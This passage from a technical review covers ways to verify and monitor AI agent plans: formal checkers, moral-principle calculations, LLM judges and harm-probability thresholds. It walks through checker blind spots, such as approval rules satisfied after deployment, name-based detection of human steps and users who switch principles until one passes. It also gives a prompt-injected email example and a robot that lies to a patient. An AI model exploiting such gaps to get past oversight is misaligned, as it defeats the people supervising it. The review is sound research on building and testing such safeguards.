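Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and they found no model-checking study on software-engineering tasks that need hundreds of actions. The number of states a checker must explore multiplies when each step has several possible outcomes and the checker has to track many facts. Length alone does not explain the gap, because a fixed sequence of 300 actions has only 301 states.

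### Proving many cases at once

Some plans have more cases than any search could cover. Suppose the robot looks up the prescribed dose d, reduces it to 40 mg if it is higher, and gives the result. The rule is never to give more than 40 mg. The checker cannot simulate the plan for every value of d, because there are infinitely many. A theorem prover treats d as an unknown number and reasons about two cases:

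- If d > 40, the robot gives 40 mg, which is within the limit.
- If d ≤ 40, the robot gives d, which is also within the limit.

Every number falls into one of these cases, so the two short arguments cover all possible prescriptions.

*Soteria* applies this method to branching plans for software agents. It requires that every tool call meet the tool's preconditions, that the plan never get stuck, and that every possible trace comply with every policy. It turns these requirements into *verification conditions*, logical statements that are true only if the plan meets the requirements, and passes them to an automated verifier called Dafny. To check policy compliance, Soteria places a statement at each point where the plan can end, and Dafny must prove it for every path that leads there.

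Soteria also limits the number of combinations by treating each sub-plan as a single action with a stated precondition and postcondition. If ten sub-plans each contain one two-way branch, the verifier can check the 20 alternatives separately and then check the main plan as a sequence of ten actions, instead of considering 1,024 combinations. However, the proof for the main plan can use only what the postconditions state. If the sub-plan for giving medicine always locks the cabinet but its postcondition doesn't say so, the verifier cannot prove that the main plan follows the cabinet rule.

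Loops need an extra statement, called an *invariant*, that remains true after every round. For a robot that gives tablets one at a time, a suitable invariant is that the total so far is at most 40 mg. In some of the work Dantas and colleagues review, a language model writes the invariants. Dafny has to prove them too, so a wrong invariant does not lead to a false proof. But without a strong enough invariant, Dafny will reject even a safe plan.

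### Checking agent workflows

Many software agents follow a workflow that a developer has laid out in advance as a graph, which is in effect a branching plan. The nodes are steps, such as calling a language model, using a tool or asking a person for approval, and the edges show which step can follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that extracts the graph automatically from workflows written with four common toolkits, so developers do not have to rewrite it in a model checker's own language.

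Agentproof first runs six checks on the structure of the graph. In one example, an agent sorts emails into urgent and normal, drafts replies and sends them, but the developer forgot to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step. The checker finds the dead end and returns the path to it: start, classify, router, normal handler, draft response. A test that used only urgent emails would not reveal the fault.

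Agentproof checks rules about order by searching pairs of graph nodes and automaton modes, as described above. The automata are small. A ban on an action needs two modes, and the rule that b must follow a within k steps needs k + 2.

Xavier and colleagues tried the checker on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects, and ten failed a rule requiring human approval.

| Defect | Workflows | Example |
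|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 2 | email draft that the agent never sends |
| Unreachable exit | 1 | brainstorming agents that take turns for ever |
| Wrongly labelled branch | 1 | debate moderator |
| Tool step with no tool declared | 1 | data cleaner |
| No human approval step | 10 | staff onboarding without approval |

The percentages show that the checker can find these faults, but not how common they are in practice, because the researchers wrote the workflows and included the defects on purpose. In one workflow, the search also caught a missing human review after an email draft, an ordering fault that ten random runs had missed.

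The human-approval rule requires only that a human step exists somewhere in the graph, so a workflow in which a person approves the newsletter but nobody approves payments would pass. An optional, stricter version deletes all the human steps and tests whether a path still leads from the start to a sensitive tool. If one does, the agent can reach the tool without approval. The human-approval rule can also be too strict. The researchers considered some of the ten failures harmless because the tasks carried little risk.

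The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. This timing excludes the search for violations of ordering rules. Xavier and colleagues ran that search only on their own workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, where it never explored more than 24 pairs. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for Agentproof their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of 18 workflows. The speed finding is more reliable than the rest because the graph algorithms are standard. Nobody has established how many faults the checker would find in workflows that other people wrote.

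### What a pass proves

For a fixed sequence of actions, a pass proves that the one trace the action model predicts from the given starting state satisfies the formula. For a branching plan or a workflow, a pass proves that every trace the model allows satisfies it. The proof is about the model, and whether it holds in the real world depends on several assumptions.

The starting state and the action model must be correct, and the model must include every outcome that matters. If the model had left out the possibility that the bolt jams, the checker would have approved the plan that failed above.

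The formula must also match what people meant. One of Agentproof's sample rules is called "deploy approval", but its formula requires approval at some point after the agent has deployed the software, so a workflow that gets approval only after deployment satisfies the rule.

The automaton must then match the formula. Agentproof's automaton for "if a occurs, b must follow" reports a violation only if a occurs a second time before b. The robot's original plan contains one dose and no locking, so this automaton would report no violation and the plan would pass. Such an automaton suits a runtime monitor, which cannot determine whether the missing action is still to come. A checker that has the complete plan can reject it if a required action is missing at the end.

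The checker's model must match the plan. For one toolkit, Agentproof identifies human steps by looking for "human" in their names. It therefore misclassifies a step called "manager review" as a call to a language model, and it would classify "humanize text" as a human step. The plan must also stay unchanged after the check. Some toolkits let agents add steps while they run, and a passing result does not cover the altered plan.

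The checker's own code must be correct. The validator VAL contains many optimisations that make its code hard to compare with the definition of the planning language. Other researchers have used theorem provers to build validators with proofs of correctness.

A rejection depends on the same assumptions, but Agentproof can also wrongly reject a workflow because it treats every branch as possible, regardless of the conditions attached to it. Suppose a workflow sends refunds above $500 to a manager, and a later step pays out refunds without approval only if they are below $500. Agentproof would find a path from a large refund to an unapproved payment, although no refund could take it. Ignoring conditions ensures that the search misses no real path, but it also causes some false rejections. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many.

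## Can moral principles be computed over a plan?

For some moral principles, a program can work out whether a plan is permissible and why. People first have to choose the principle and state which actions and outcomes are good or bad, and by how much.

### Extending principles from actions to plans

Moral philosophers usually ask whether a single action is permissible. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends several moral principles to sequences of actions. Judging each action alone can give the wrong answer. Breaking down a door, for example, only does damage unless the agent later uses the opening to rescue someone.

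Their action model also includes events that happen by themselves at set times, such as a fire spreading. A function u assigns every action and every fact a number, which is negative if it is morally bad, zero if neutral and positive if good. The value of a state, u(s), is the sum of the values of all the facts true in it. This sum leaves out the values of actions, because on some moral views an act such as lying is wrong whatever its consequences.

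A plan π = (a₁, …, aₙ) that ends in state sₙ is permissible under each principle on the following condition:

- **Deontology:** u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action aᵢ, so the plan contains no action that is bad in itself.
- **Utilitarianism:** u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′, so no other plan leads to a better result.
- **Do-no-harm:** every bad fact that is true in sₙ would still be true if the agent skipped any of the plan's actions, in any combination.

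To test do-no-harm, the checker simulates the plan again with some actions left out, skipping any later action whose preconditions no longer hold. The plan fails if a harm disappears in any of these shortened versions. Suppose a robot bandages a bleeding patient and then removes the bandage, and the bleeding restarts. The plan fails because without the last action the patient would not be bleeding at the end. The same plan would pass Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule, which protects only conditions that held at the start.

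### The burning house

A house is on fire, and a resident who doesn't believe the alarm has locked herself in. A robot outside has three options:

- **Plan A:** tell her, falsely, that her daughter is at the door, so that she unlocks it and comes out.
- **Plan B:** break the door and lead her out.
- **Plan C:** do nothing, in which case she dies.

Suppose the modeller gives her survival a value of +10, her death −10 and a broken door −2. Lying is a bad action with a value of −1, and everything else is neutral.

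| Plan | Final state | u(sₙ) | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lie | alive, door intact | 10 | fails | passes | passes |
| B: break the door | alive, door broken | 8 | passes | fails | fails |
| C: do nothing | dead, door intact | −10 | passes | fails | passes |

Plan A fails deontology because it contains a lie. The size of the −1 makes no difference, since the condition depends only on the sign. The plan passes the other two tests because it leads to the best reachable state, which contains no bad fact. The lie does not lower that state's total value because the −1 belongs to the action.

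Plan B passes deontology because breaking a door is neutral as an action. It fails utilitarianism by two points, since the lie would have saved the door as well as the resident. It also fails do-no-harm, because the door would be intact if the robot had not broken it. The resident would then have died, but the definition covers only harms present at the end of the original plan, so her death does not count.

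Plan C is empty, so it contains no bad action, and it passes do-no-harm because it has no actions to skip. Lindner and colleagues point out that the empty plan always passes this test. An ordinary validity check would reject Plan C because it doesn't reach the goal.

No plan passes all three tests, so a checker that required all three would reject every plan. The robot would then do nothing, which is the same as following Plan C.

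Lindner and colleagues also formalise a stricter rule, based on Asimov's First Law, that covers inaction. Under this rule, a plan may end with a bad fact only if no alternative plan could have prevented it. Plans B and C fail and Plan A passes. In other cases, such as the trolley problem, the rule permits no plan. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Either choice leads to a death that the other would have prevented.

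### Double effect

Many people think it is permissible to pull the lever but not to save the five by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The numbers of deaths are the same. The *doctrine of double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, separates the cases by asking whether the harm is a means to the good result or a side effect of it. Lindner and colleagues give five conditions for a plan:

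1. It passes the deontology test.
2. At least one of its goals is good.
3. None of its goals is bad.
4. No bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal.
5. u(sₙ) > 0, so the good in the final state outweighs the bad.

For condition 4, the checker deletes effects instead of actions. A fact is a means to a goal if removing it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from achieving the goal. In the lever case, the checker deletes the death on the side track, and the five still survive because the trolley has turned away. The death is therefore a side effect, and the plan passes. In the footbridge case, the five die if the man does not land on the track, so his death is a means. Pushing him fails condition 4, and also condition 1 if the modeller has marked pushing as a bad action.

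An earlier definition of a means relied on the order of actions and did not compare what would have happened otherwise. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) proposed a double-effect layer that could verify an existing AI system, and sketched how to apply it to plans. Under its definition, if an action needs fact e₁ and a later action produces fact e₂, then e₁ counts as a means to e₂. Lindner and colleagues, in a 2018 version of their own paper, tested this definition on a robot that announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. Serving Bob requires that he want tea, so the definition makes his wanting tea a means to Alice's having it, even though she would still have got hers if he had not wanted any.

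The checker has to try different combinations of deletions because one deletion may not reveal a means. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle, the room goes dark only when both actions are deleted. Deleting everything at once doesn't work either. If a plan presses a light switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, while deleting only one changes it.

Whether Plan B for the burning house satisfies double effect can depend on how the modeller describes breaking the door, even though the situation is the same. Suppose the modeller writes that breaking the door makes it "broken", and that leading the resident out requires a broken door. If the checker deletes "broken", the robot cannot reach her and she dies, so the damage is a means and Plan B fails. The modeller could instead give the action two effects, "way open" and "door damaged", and require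 only the first for the rescue. The damage is then a side effect, and Plan B passes.

### How hard each principle is to check

Lindner and colleagues proved how the difficulty of checking a plan depends on the principle.

| Principle | What the checker must rule out | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | a bad action in the plan | polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | a set of actions whose removal prevents a harm | co-NP-complete |
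| Double effect | a set of harmful effects whose removal loses a goal | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | any plan that reaches a better state | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's rule | any plan that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

Checking a plan against deontology takes one pass through it. Checking do-no-harm means looking for actions that could be skipped to avoid a harm, and a plan of 30 actions has more than a billion shortened versions. This check is co-NP-complete, which means that a violation is quick to confirm once the right version is found, but no known method quickly rules out all the versions in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a plan, with one action for each true-or-false variable. Skipping an action makes its variable false, so finding a set of skipped actions that avoids the harm solves the puzzle.

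Utilitarianism and Asimov's rule require the checker to consider plans that nobody has proposed. Checking a plan against either principle is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether a planning task has any solution. A checker for these principles must therefore include a planner or something equally powerful.

### Ranking values

Each principle so far judges a plan separately, and none of them specifies what to do when their verdicts conflict. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) represents each value as a formula in temporal logic and sorts the formulas into levels Ω₁, …, Ωₘ, with the most important first. The checker compares two plans by the level 1 formulas that their traces satisfy. If one plan does better, it ranks higher regardless of the lower levels. If they are equal, the checker compares them at level 2.

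One plan can count as "better" than another if it satisfies every formula the other does and at least one more, but some plans can't be compared this way. Counting the formulas each plan satisfies makes every pair comparable, but the count depends on how the author divides a value into formulas, as in the PDDL3 tourist example.

In the burning house example, the values might be life (the resident is alive at the end), honesty (the robot never lies) and property (the door is never broken). Each plan satisfies exactly two of them, so the choice between plans depends on how the values are ranked.

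| Ranking, most important first | Best plan |
|---|---|
| life, honesty, property | B |
| honesty, life, property | B |
| life, property, honesty | A |
| property, life, honesty | A |
| honesty, property, life | C |
| property, honesty, life | C |

Each of the six rankings of life, honesty and property produces a winner, and each plan wins under two of them. Plan C wins only if life ranks last. Otherwise, the choice between Plans A and B depends only on whether honesty ranks above property.

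Grandi and colleagues give the example of a childcare robot with one toy and two children. The highest-ranked values are that each child should have a toy, and the lowest is that both should have the same number of toys. Under this ranking, the best the robot can do is give the toy to one child. If equality is ranked above the other values instead, the robot should keep the toy, because then both children have none.

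As in Weld and Etzioni's ranking, no number of minor values, such as politeness, can outweigh safety. Ranking also suits a filter with several candidate plans, because comparing two plans takes only polynomial time, while proving that no better plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

The robot's plan may not settle the outcome if other agents are acting too. Suppose several agents share a bin that one of them should empty. An agent that judges plans by their best possible outcome has no reason to empty it, because someone else might. Judging by the worst outcome can be just as unhelpful. In the toy example, the children could always combine to defeat the robot's plan, so all its plans have equally bad worst cases. Grandi and colleagues therefore add two tests of blame. An agent is *actively* blameworthy if its plan guarantees that a value will be violated, and *passively* blameworthy if, given what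 the others do, it could have prevented the violation, for example by emptying the bin.

### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain morals

Grandi and colleagues assume that every action has a known result and that all agents share one ranking. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Pereira and colleagues drop the first assumption and let moral theories share a rank when the people responsible cannot decide between them. They assess plans whose branches have probabilities, using a procedure the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls *hypothetical retrospection*. For each way the plan could turn out, they check whether the agent would then have good reason to regret the decision.

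An outcome of plan π counts as regrettable under a moral theory if two things are true of some alternative plan:

- The alternative could have led to an outcome that the theory rates higher.
- The alternative already looked better under that theory when the agent made the choice.

The second condition prevents bad luck from counting as a reason for regret. In one example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it will have no regret, because the risk was worth taking. A plan's *non-acceptability* is the sum of the probabilities of its regrettable outcomes, counting an outcome more than once if there are several objections to it. The beauty product scores 1 and the research scores 0, so the research is the better choice.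 If a higher-ranked theory favours the plan, it blocks objections from the theories below it.

Kolker and colleagues tested their planner on a dilemma from the literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in 200 minutes. He has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes he goes without it. His neighbour Carla has some insulin, but she would have a 10% chance of dying in every ten minutes she went without it.

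| Theories and their ranks | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare equal | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | steal | 0 |
| Both equal, with an equal ban on stealing | steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare equal to a ban on stealing without compensation, both above Carla's | steal and leave the most money | 0.147 |

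When the theories have equal rank, the score can reflect a dilemma even though the planner still picks a plan. For example, the ban on stealing more than doubles the score without changing what Hal should do. A score of 0 does not mean the outcome is good. When Carla comes first, Hal waits and almost certainly dies, yet the score is 0 because no objection on his behalf can override hers.

The procedure must compare every possible course of events under one plan with those under the others, and the number of courses can grow exponentially. The insulin problem has only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

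### Explaining the verdict

Since each principle is a logical formula, a program can work out which facts made it true or false. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, distinguish sufficient from necessary reasons. Suppose the robot at the burning house lies to the resident and also threatens her, and both actions are bad. Each action is a sufficient reason for the plan to fail deontology, but neither is necessary, because the other would still make the plan fail. Someone who wants to fix the plan therefore needs to know about both.

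People often also want to know how one plan compares with another. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a care robot that tries to make an elderly man named Frank exercise by lying to him that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. A moderator suggests that the robot beg him instead. The system adds this suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint, gets a new plan from the same planner and tests both plans under the moral principle the moderator has chosen. It then reports that the first plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, while the second is permissible because begging him is not bad.

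A later version can also find a plan that includes the user's suggestion and obeys the chosen principle. If no such plan exists, it drops the principle, finds a plan that includes the suggestion and explains what is wrong with that plan. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a robot's judgements. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read the robot's verdict on the trolley lever, with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm, and rated how likely the robot was to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge.

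The deontology and utilitarianism groups both read that pulling the lever was permissible, but the utilitarianism group thought it significantly more likely that the robot would approve of the push. Since both groups read the same verdict, they must have inferred this from the explanation. Explanations that also described the alternative action had no significant advantage over those that did not. The study covered only one pair of dilemmas with one action each, so it does not show whether people could follow an explanation of a long plan.

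### Disputed inputs

The modeller chose the values in the burning house example, and small changes to them alter the verdicts. If the modeller counts being deceived as a harm and adds it to the final state with a value of −3, Plan A's total falls from 10 to 7, so Plan B is now better under utilitarianism. Plan A also fails the do-no-harm principle, because the resident would not have been deceived without the lie.

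The model also determines what counts as a cause. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, criticise two common shortcuts. One is to write a death into the model as a direct effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it equivalent to shooting someone. The 2022 study of explanations models the lever this way, while in Lindner and colleagues' model the lever moves the trolley, and the trolley causes the death. The other is to compare the world before and after, and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shoots someone on the track before the trolley arrives, the person at the lever gets the blame for the death.

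Harms with more than one sufficient cause are harder still. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, two factories discharge waste into a lake at the same time, and either discharge alone would leave a village without drinkable water. Under the do-no-harm definition above, a checker for one factory would treat the other's discharge as an outside event, find that the water is undrinkable whether or not its own factory acts, and approve the plan. The other factory's checker would do the same, so both plans would go ahead and the village would lose its drinkable water. Sarmiento and colleagues propose a different definition of causation, under which both factories are causes.

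Finally, none of these programs chooses the principle. That is a moral decision, which Kolker and colleagues leave to the owners, regulators and people affected by a system. If users can change the principle at will, the check may not constrain them. In an example from the 2022 study, a railway conductor learns that pulling the lever is impermissible under do-no-harm, asks again under utilitarianism, gets approval and pulls it. The conductor may have thought the matter through, but a less scrupulous user could switch principles until one permits the plan.

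Defenders of the approach can answer that any method of judging plans involves such choices, and that here they are at least written down. Kolker and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, whose arguments an inquiry could reproduce. In the burning house example, anyone can see that the door counts as −2 and rerun the check with another number to find out which disagreements matter. Under do-no-harm, Plan B fails whether the door counts as −2 or −0.01, so instead of arguing about the value, the parties have to decide whether a broken door is a harm at all when someone's life is at stake.

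This answer is convincing for values and rankings that appear in the model, but people can overlook what the modeller left out. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of a program that judges whether to make a vaccine compulsory by weighing personal liberty against collective safety. The judgement should change if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and again if most of them belong to one ethnic group. If allergies aren't in the model, they won't appear in the explanation, and only a reviewer who already knows about them can object.

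## How well do language models and people judge plans?

The checkers described so far need a formula, a ranking or a table of moral values. A learned checker can work from instructions in ordinary language or from examples of people's choices, so it can cover objections that nobody has formalised. But nobody can prove that a trained model will never accept a bad plan. Researchers have to test it on plans with known faults to find out how often it is wrong.

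### How a learned checker reaches a verdict

The simplest learned checker is an *LLM judge*, a language model that receives a goal, a plan and a written list of criteria (a *rubric*), and returns a verdict with reasons. The criteria stay in ordinary language, so there is no risk of mistranslating them into logic. However, the judge may interpret the same criterion differently from one plan to the next.

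Google offers companies a judge of this kind for their software agents, under the name "semantic governance policies". According to Google Cloud, the judge receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the available tools, the company's rules and the agent's proposed tool call. It checks whether the call matches the user's request and obeys the rules. If a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75 and a customer wants $89 back, the judge denies the call and gives a reason. Comparing the call with the user's request guards against hidden instructions. For example, if an incoming email tells the agent to forward all mail to a stranger, the judge should block this because the user never asked for it.

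This judge is a runtime monitor because it examines one call at a time, but a judge of whole plans works the same way. The feature was still a preview in November 2026. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes a Google engineer's warning that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. The engineer recommends a dry run before the judge blocks any calls. The judge also has access only to the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. If a rule forbids sharing results before the earnings date, someone has to supply the date. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the agent must also receive its model's replies whole, not streamed.

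A *reward model* learns from comparisons instead of written criteria. People look at two plans, A and B, and choose one. The model learns to give each plan a score R, usually on the assumption that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Two plans with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a plan's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. Adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so no particular score separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones.

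Researchers usually describe a judge's accuracy by its *recall*, the share of real faults that it flags, and its *precision*, the share of its flags that are real faults. A judge with low recall accepts many faulty plans. Precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how common faults are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of 10,000 plans are harmful, it flags 4,500 harmful plans and 50 harmless ones, so its precision is 99%. If only ten are harmful, it flags nine of them and about 100 harmless ones, so its precision is 8%.

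### Finding mistakes in household plans

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as judges of plans. The plans came from 100 recorded sessions in which people steered a simulated robot through 15 kinds of household task. The researchers marked by hand which of 1,408 actions were mistakes. The judges read each plan as text, with no simulator or camera image, and flagged actions to remove and missing steps. They caught mistakes such as switching off a microwave that was never on, picking up a remote control while cooking, and slicing the bread without assembling the sandwich.

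| Judge, one pass | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% |

In a second experiment, another language model revised the plan after each round of criticism, for up to five rounds. No judge achieved both of the maximums given in the paper's summary, 90% recall and 100% precision. GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall with 80% precision in one pairing. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but found only 62% to 68% of the mistakes. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision.

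If the judge finds 89% of mistakes and misses the rest independently of one another, it will find every mistake in a plan with five mistakes only 56% of the time. The revisions ended within three rounds in 96.5% of cases, but they end when the judge has no more objections, even if mistakes remain.

The judges did worst when they had to connect distant steps. They often missed that the robot had picked up an object long before it was needed. They also flagged some useful actions as redundant, such as picking up a plate a second time while setting the table.

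All of these are task errors. Nobody labelled the plans for danger, so the study gives no estimate of how often a judge would notice a dangerous step, such as leaving a hot pan within a child's reach. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher. The trade-off between recall and precision will remain, because a judge that is quicker to flag doubtful steps catches more mistakes but also raises more false alarms.

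### Asking how an action could be wrong

What a judge finds also depends on the question it is asked. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the bill's amount and finds the guest list on the invitation. Everything it looks up supports splitting the bill among everyone on the list, but one guest had cancelled by message. An agent that asks who on the list might have stayed at home has a reason to search the messages.

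Their system, BlackSwan, applies this idea to every action that would change something:

1. **Expect:** the language model states what the action should achieve.
2. **Suspect:** it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and links each one to a part of the code it is about to run.
3. **Test:** it looks for evidence about each suspicion, using only actions that change nothing.

If the evidence confirms a suspicion, the system withholds the action and the model drafts another. If it confirms none, the action goes ahead, even when some suspicions can't be settled in advance. The model must list all its suspicions before it looks anything up, because otherwise it tends to list only those it predicts the evidence won't confirm.

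Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications in which an agent runs errands for a user and automatic tests examine the results. On the 417 harder tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model completed 58.4% with no check and 84.7% with BlackSwan. The best competing system was ACCORD, which looks for evidence in favour of each action. Its developers reported 69.8%, and Oh and colleagues got 63.5% when they rebuilt it.

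A further experiment separated the two ideas, with the model's extended reasoning switched off:

| Question | List written before testing | Doubts formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Changing the question alone made almost no difference, writing the list first added 3.4 points, and doing both added 9 points. Telling a judge to "look for problems" may therefore help little unless the judge must also name specific problems before it examines the evidence.

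BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, against 8.4% for ACCORD. A high rejection rate could just mean that BlackSwan rejects too many good actions, so it is more informative to compare how often each system rejected the last action in failed and successful tasks. BlackSwan rejected it in 2.9% of successful tasks and 20.7% of failed ones, so it still accepted the last action in about four out of five failed tasks. ACCORD rejected the last action more often in successful tasks (4.1%) than in failed ones (1.8%).

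The checks are also expensive. On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The gain was smallest on the fourth and most capable model, GLM-5.3-Flash, where the completion rate rose from 77.5% to 83.5%.

Every agent's most common error was leaving out a change that the task required. BlackSwan reduced these omissions to 16.1 per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. Checking single actions is a poor way to find omissions, because they leave no action to examine until the agent declares the task finished.

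AppWorld mainly measures task errors. Its tests also fail an agent that makes unwanted changes, which is closer to measuring harm, and BlackSwan made 26% fewer of these changes than ACCORD. However, the tests treat deleting the wrong playlist and paying the wrong person as equal failures, so the scores do not reflect how serious the damage would be.

### Choosing the plan that people prefer

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies plans for repairing harm caused by an agent. In one scenario, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's public chat channel instead of a private one. It can delete the message, check who still has access and tell the people affected, or do only some of these.

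To find out what people want from such a plan, the researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of plans and explain their choices. They drew up a rubric from 40 responses, with eight criteria including speed, thoroughness, the risk of new harms, and respect for the user's right to decide. They then had 230 people judge 1,130 pairs of plans. People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even if these were less thorough or did less for long-term prevention. How much each criterion mattered depended on the situation. For example, communication and consulting the user mattered more in scenarios about mental health support.

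The researchers built two checkers from this material. One was an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, which compared ten candidate plans in pairs using the rubric in its instructions. The other was a reward model, a small language model trained on the 1,130 comparisons. In 50 scenarios on a Linux desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the plan each checker picked, and people compared the complete recoveries.

| Who chose the plan | Gain in rating points | Estimated preference over no checker |
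|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with rubric | 75 | 61% |
| Reward model | 120 | 67% |

The reward model did better although it has only 0.6 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that it learned how much each criterion matters in a given situation, which the rubric leaves to the judge.

Two people often disagreed about the same pair of plans. The researchers measured agreement on 130 pairs with Cohen's kappa:

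κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two people agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. The result was 0.15. If people choose each option equally often, they agreed on about 57.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real differences in values, but careless answers or plans of similar quality would also lower it. Asking the same people again after a few weeks would help separate these explanations, since someone with firm values should make the same choice twice.

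The study measured preferences, and people can prefer a harmful plan. They may like a quick repair that leaves an intruder with a way back in, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score it highly too. The researchers also assumed that another program had already detected the harm, so they did not test whether either checker could recognise it.

### Rejecting plans above a harm threshold

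Another kind of checker estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above a limit. The difficulty is that several theories about the world may fit the available data, and the dangerous one may look unlikely. Suppose a care robot plans to give a patient a new medicine:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
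| The patient tolerates it | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| The patient is slightly sensitive | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| The patient is allergic | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.042. With a limit of 0.05, a checker that uses this average approves the plan, even though the probability of harm is 0.60 if the patient is allergic.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. Their checker picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product, which here is the allergy, and uses its estimate of 0.60. The plan fails. They prove that, with enough data,

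P(harm | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D)

where τ\* is the true theory, x is the situation and the proposed action, and D is the data. The argument is short. Because τ̃ has the largest product, P(τ̃ | D) × P(harm | x, τ̃, D) is at least as large as the same product for τ\*. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, so P(τ̃ | D) is no larger than P(τ\* | D). The product for τ̃ can then be the larger one only if its harm estimate is at least as high as that of τ\*.

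This proof requires that the true theory be on the checker's list with a prior probability above zero, that the list be countable, and that no two theories make identical predictions. The observations must also be independent and come from one fixed distribution. Agents break this last condition because their actions affect what they see next. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data is enough.

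A second bound does not require independent data. The checker ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all higher-ranked theories. It then uses the highest harm estimate among these. If α is smaller than δ × P(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate never falls below the true probability of harm.

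In the medicine example, if the three theories started out equally likely and the designers accept a δ of 10%, the guarantee holds only when α is less than 0.033. With α = 0.02, the checker keeps the allergy theory and rejects the plan. With α = 0.1, which is too high for the guarantee, it drops that theory, estimates the harm at 0.02 and approves the plan.

A longer list of theories makes this much harder, because each theory starts with a smaller prior and α has to shrink too. The checker then keeps nearly every theory, including some that predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues observed this in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules. The agent had to learn the rule, but the game exploded if any single reward was too high. This imitated a business whose profits conflict with safety. For a δ of 5%, α would have to be below 0.00005. The checker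 prevented most explosions when α was close to 0, but it did so by rejecting almost every action. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed about as well as the simple average.

The game measured harm directly, although the harm was simulated and easy to define. It also showed a problem with limiting the risk of each action separately. With a 10% limit, many games ended in explosions even when the checker knew the true rule. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion, so a limit for a whole plan has to account for the combined risk.

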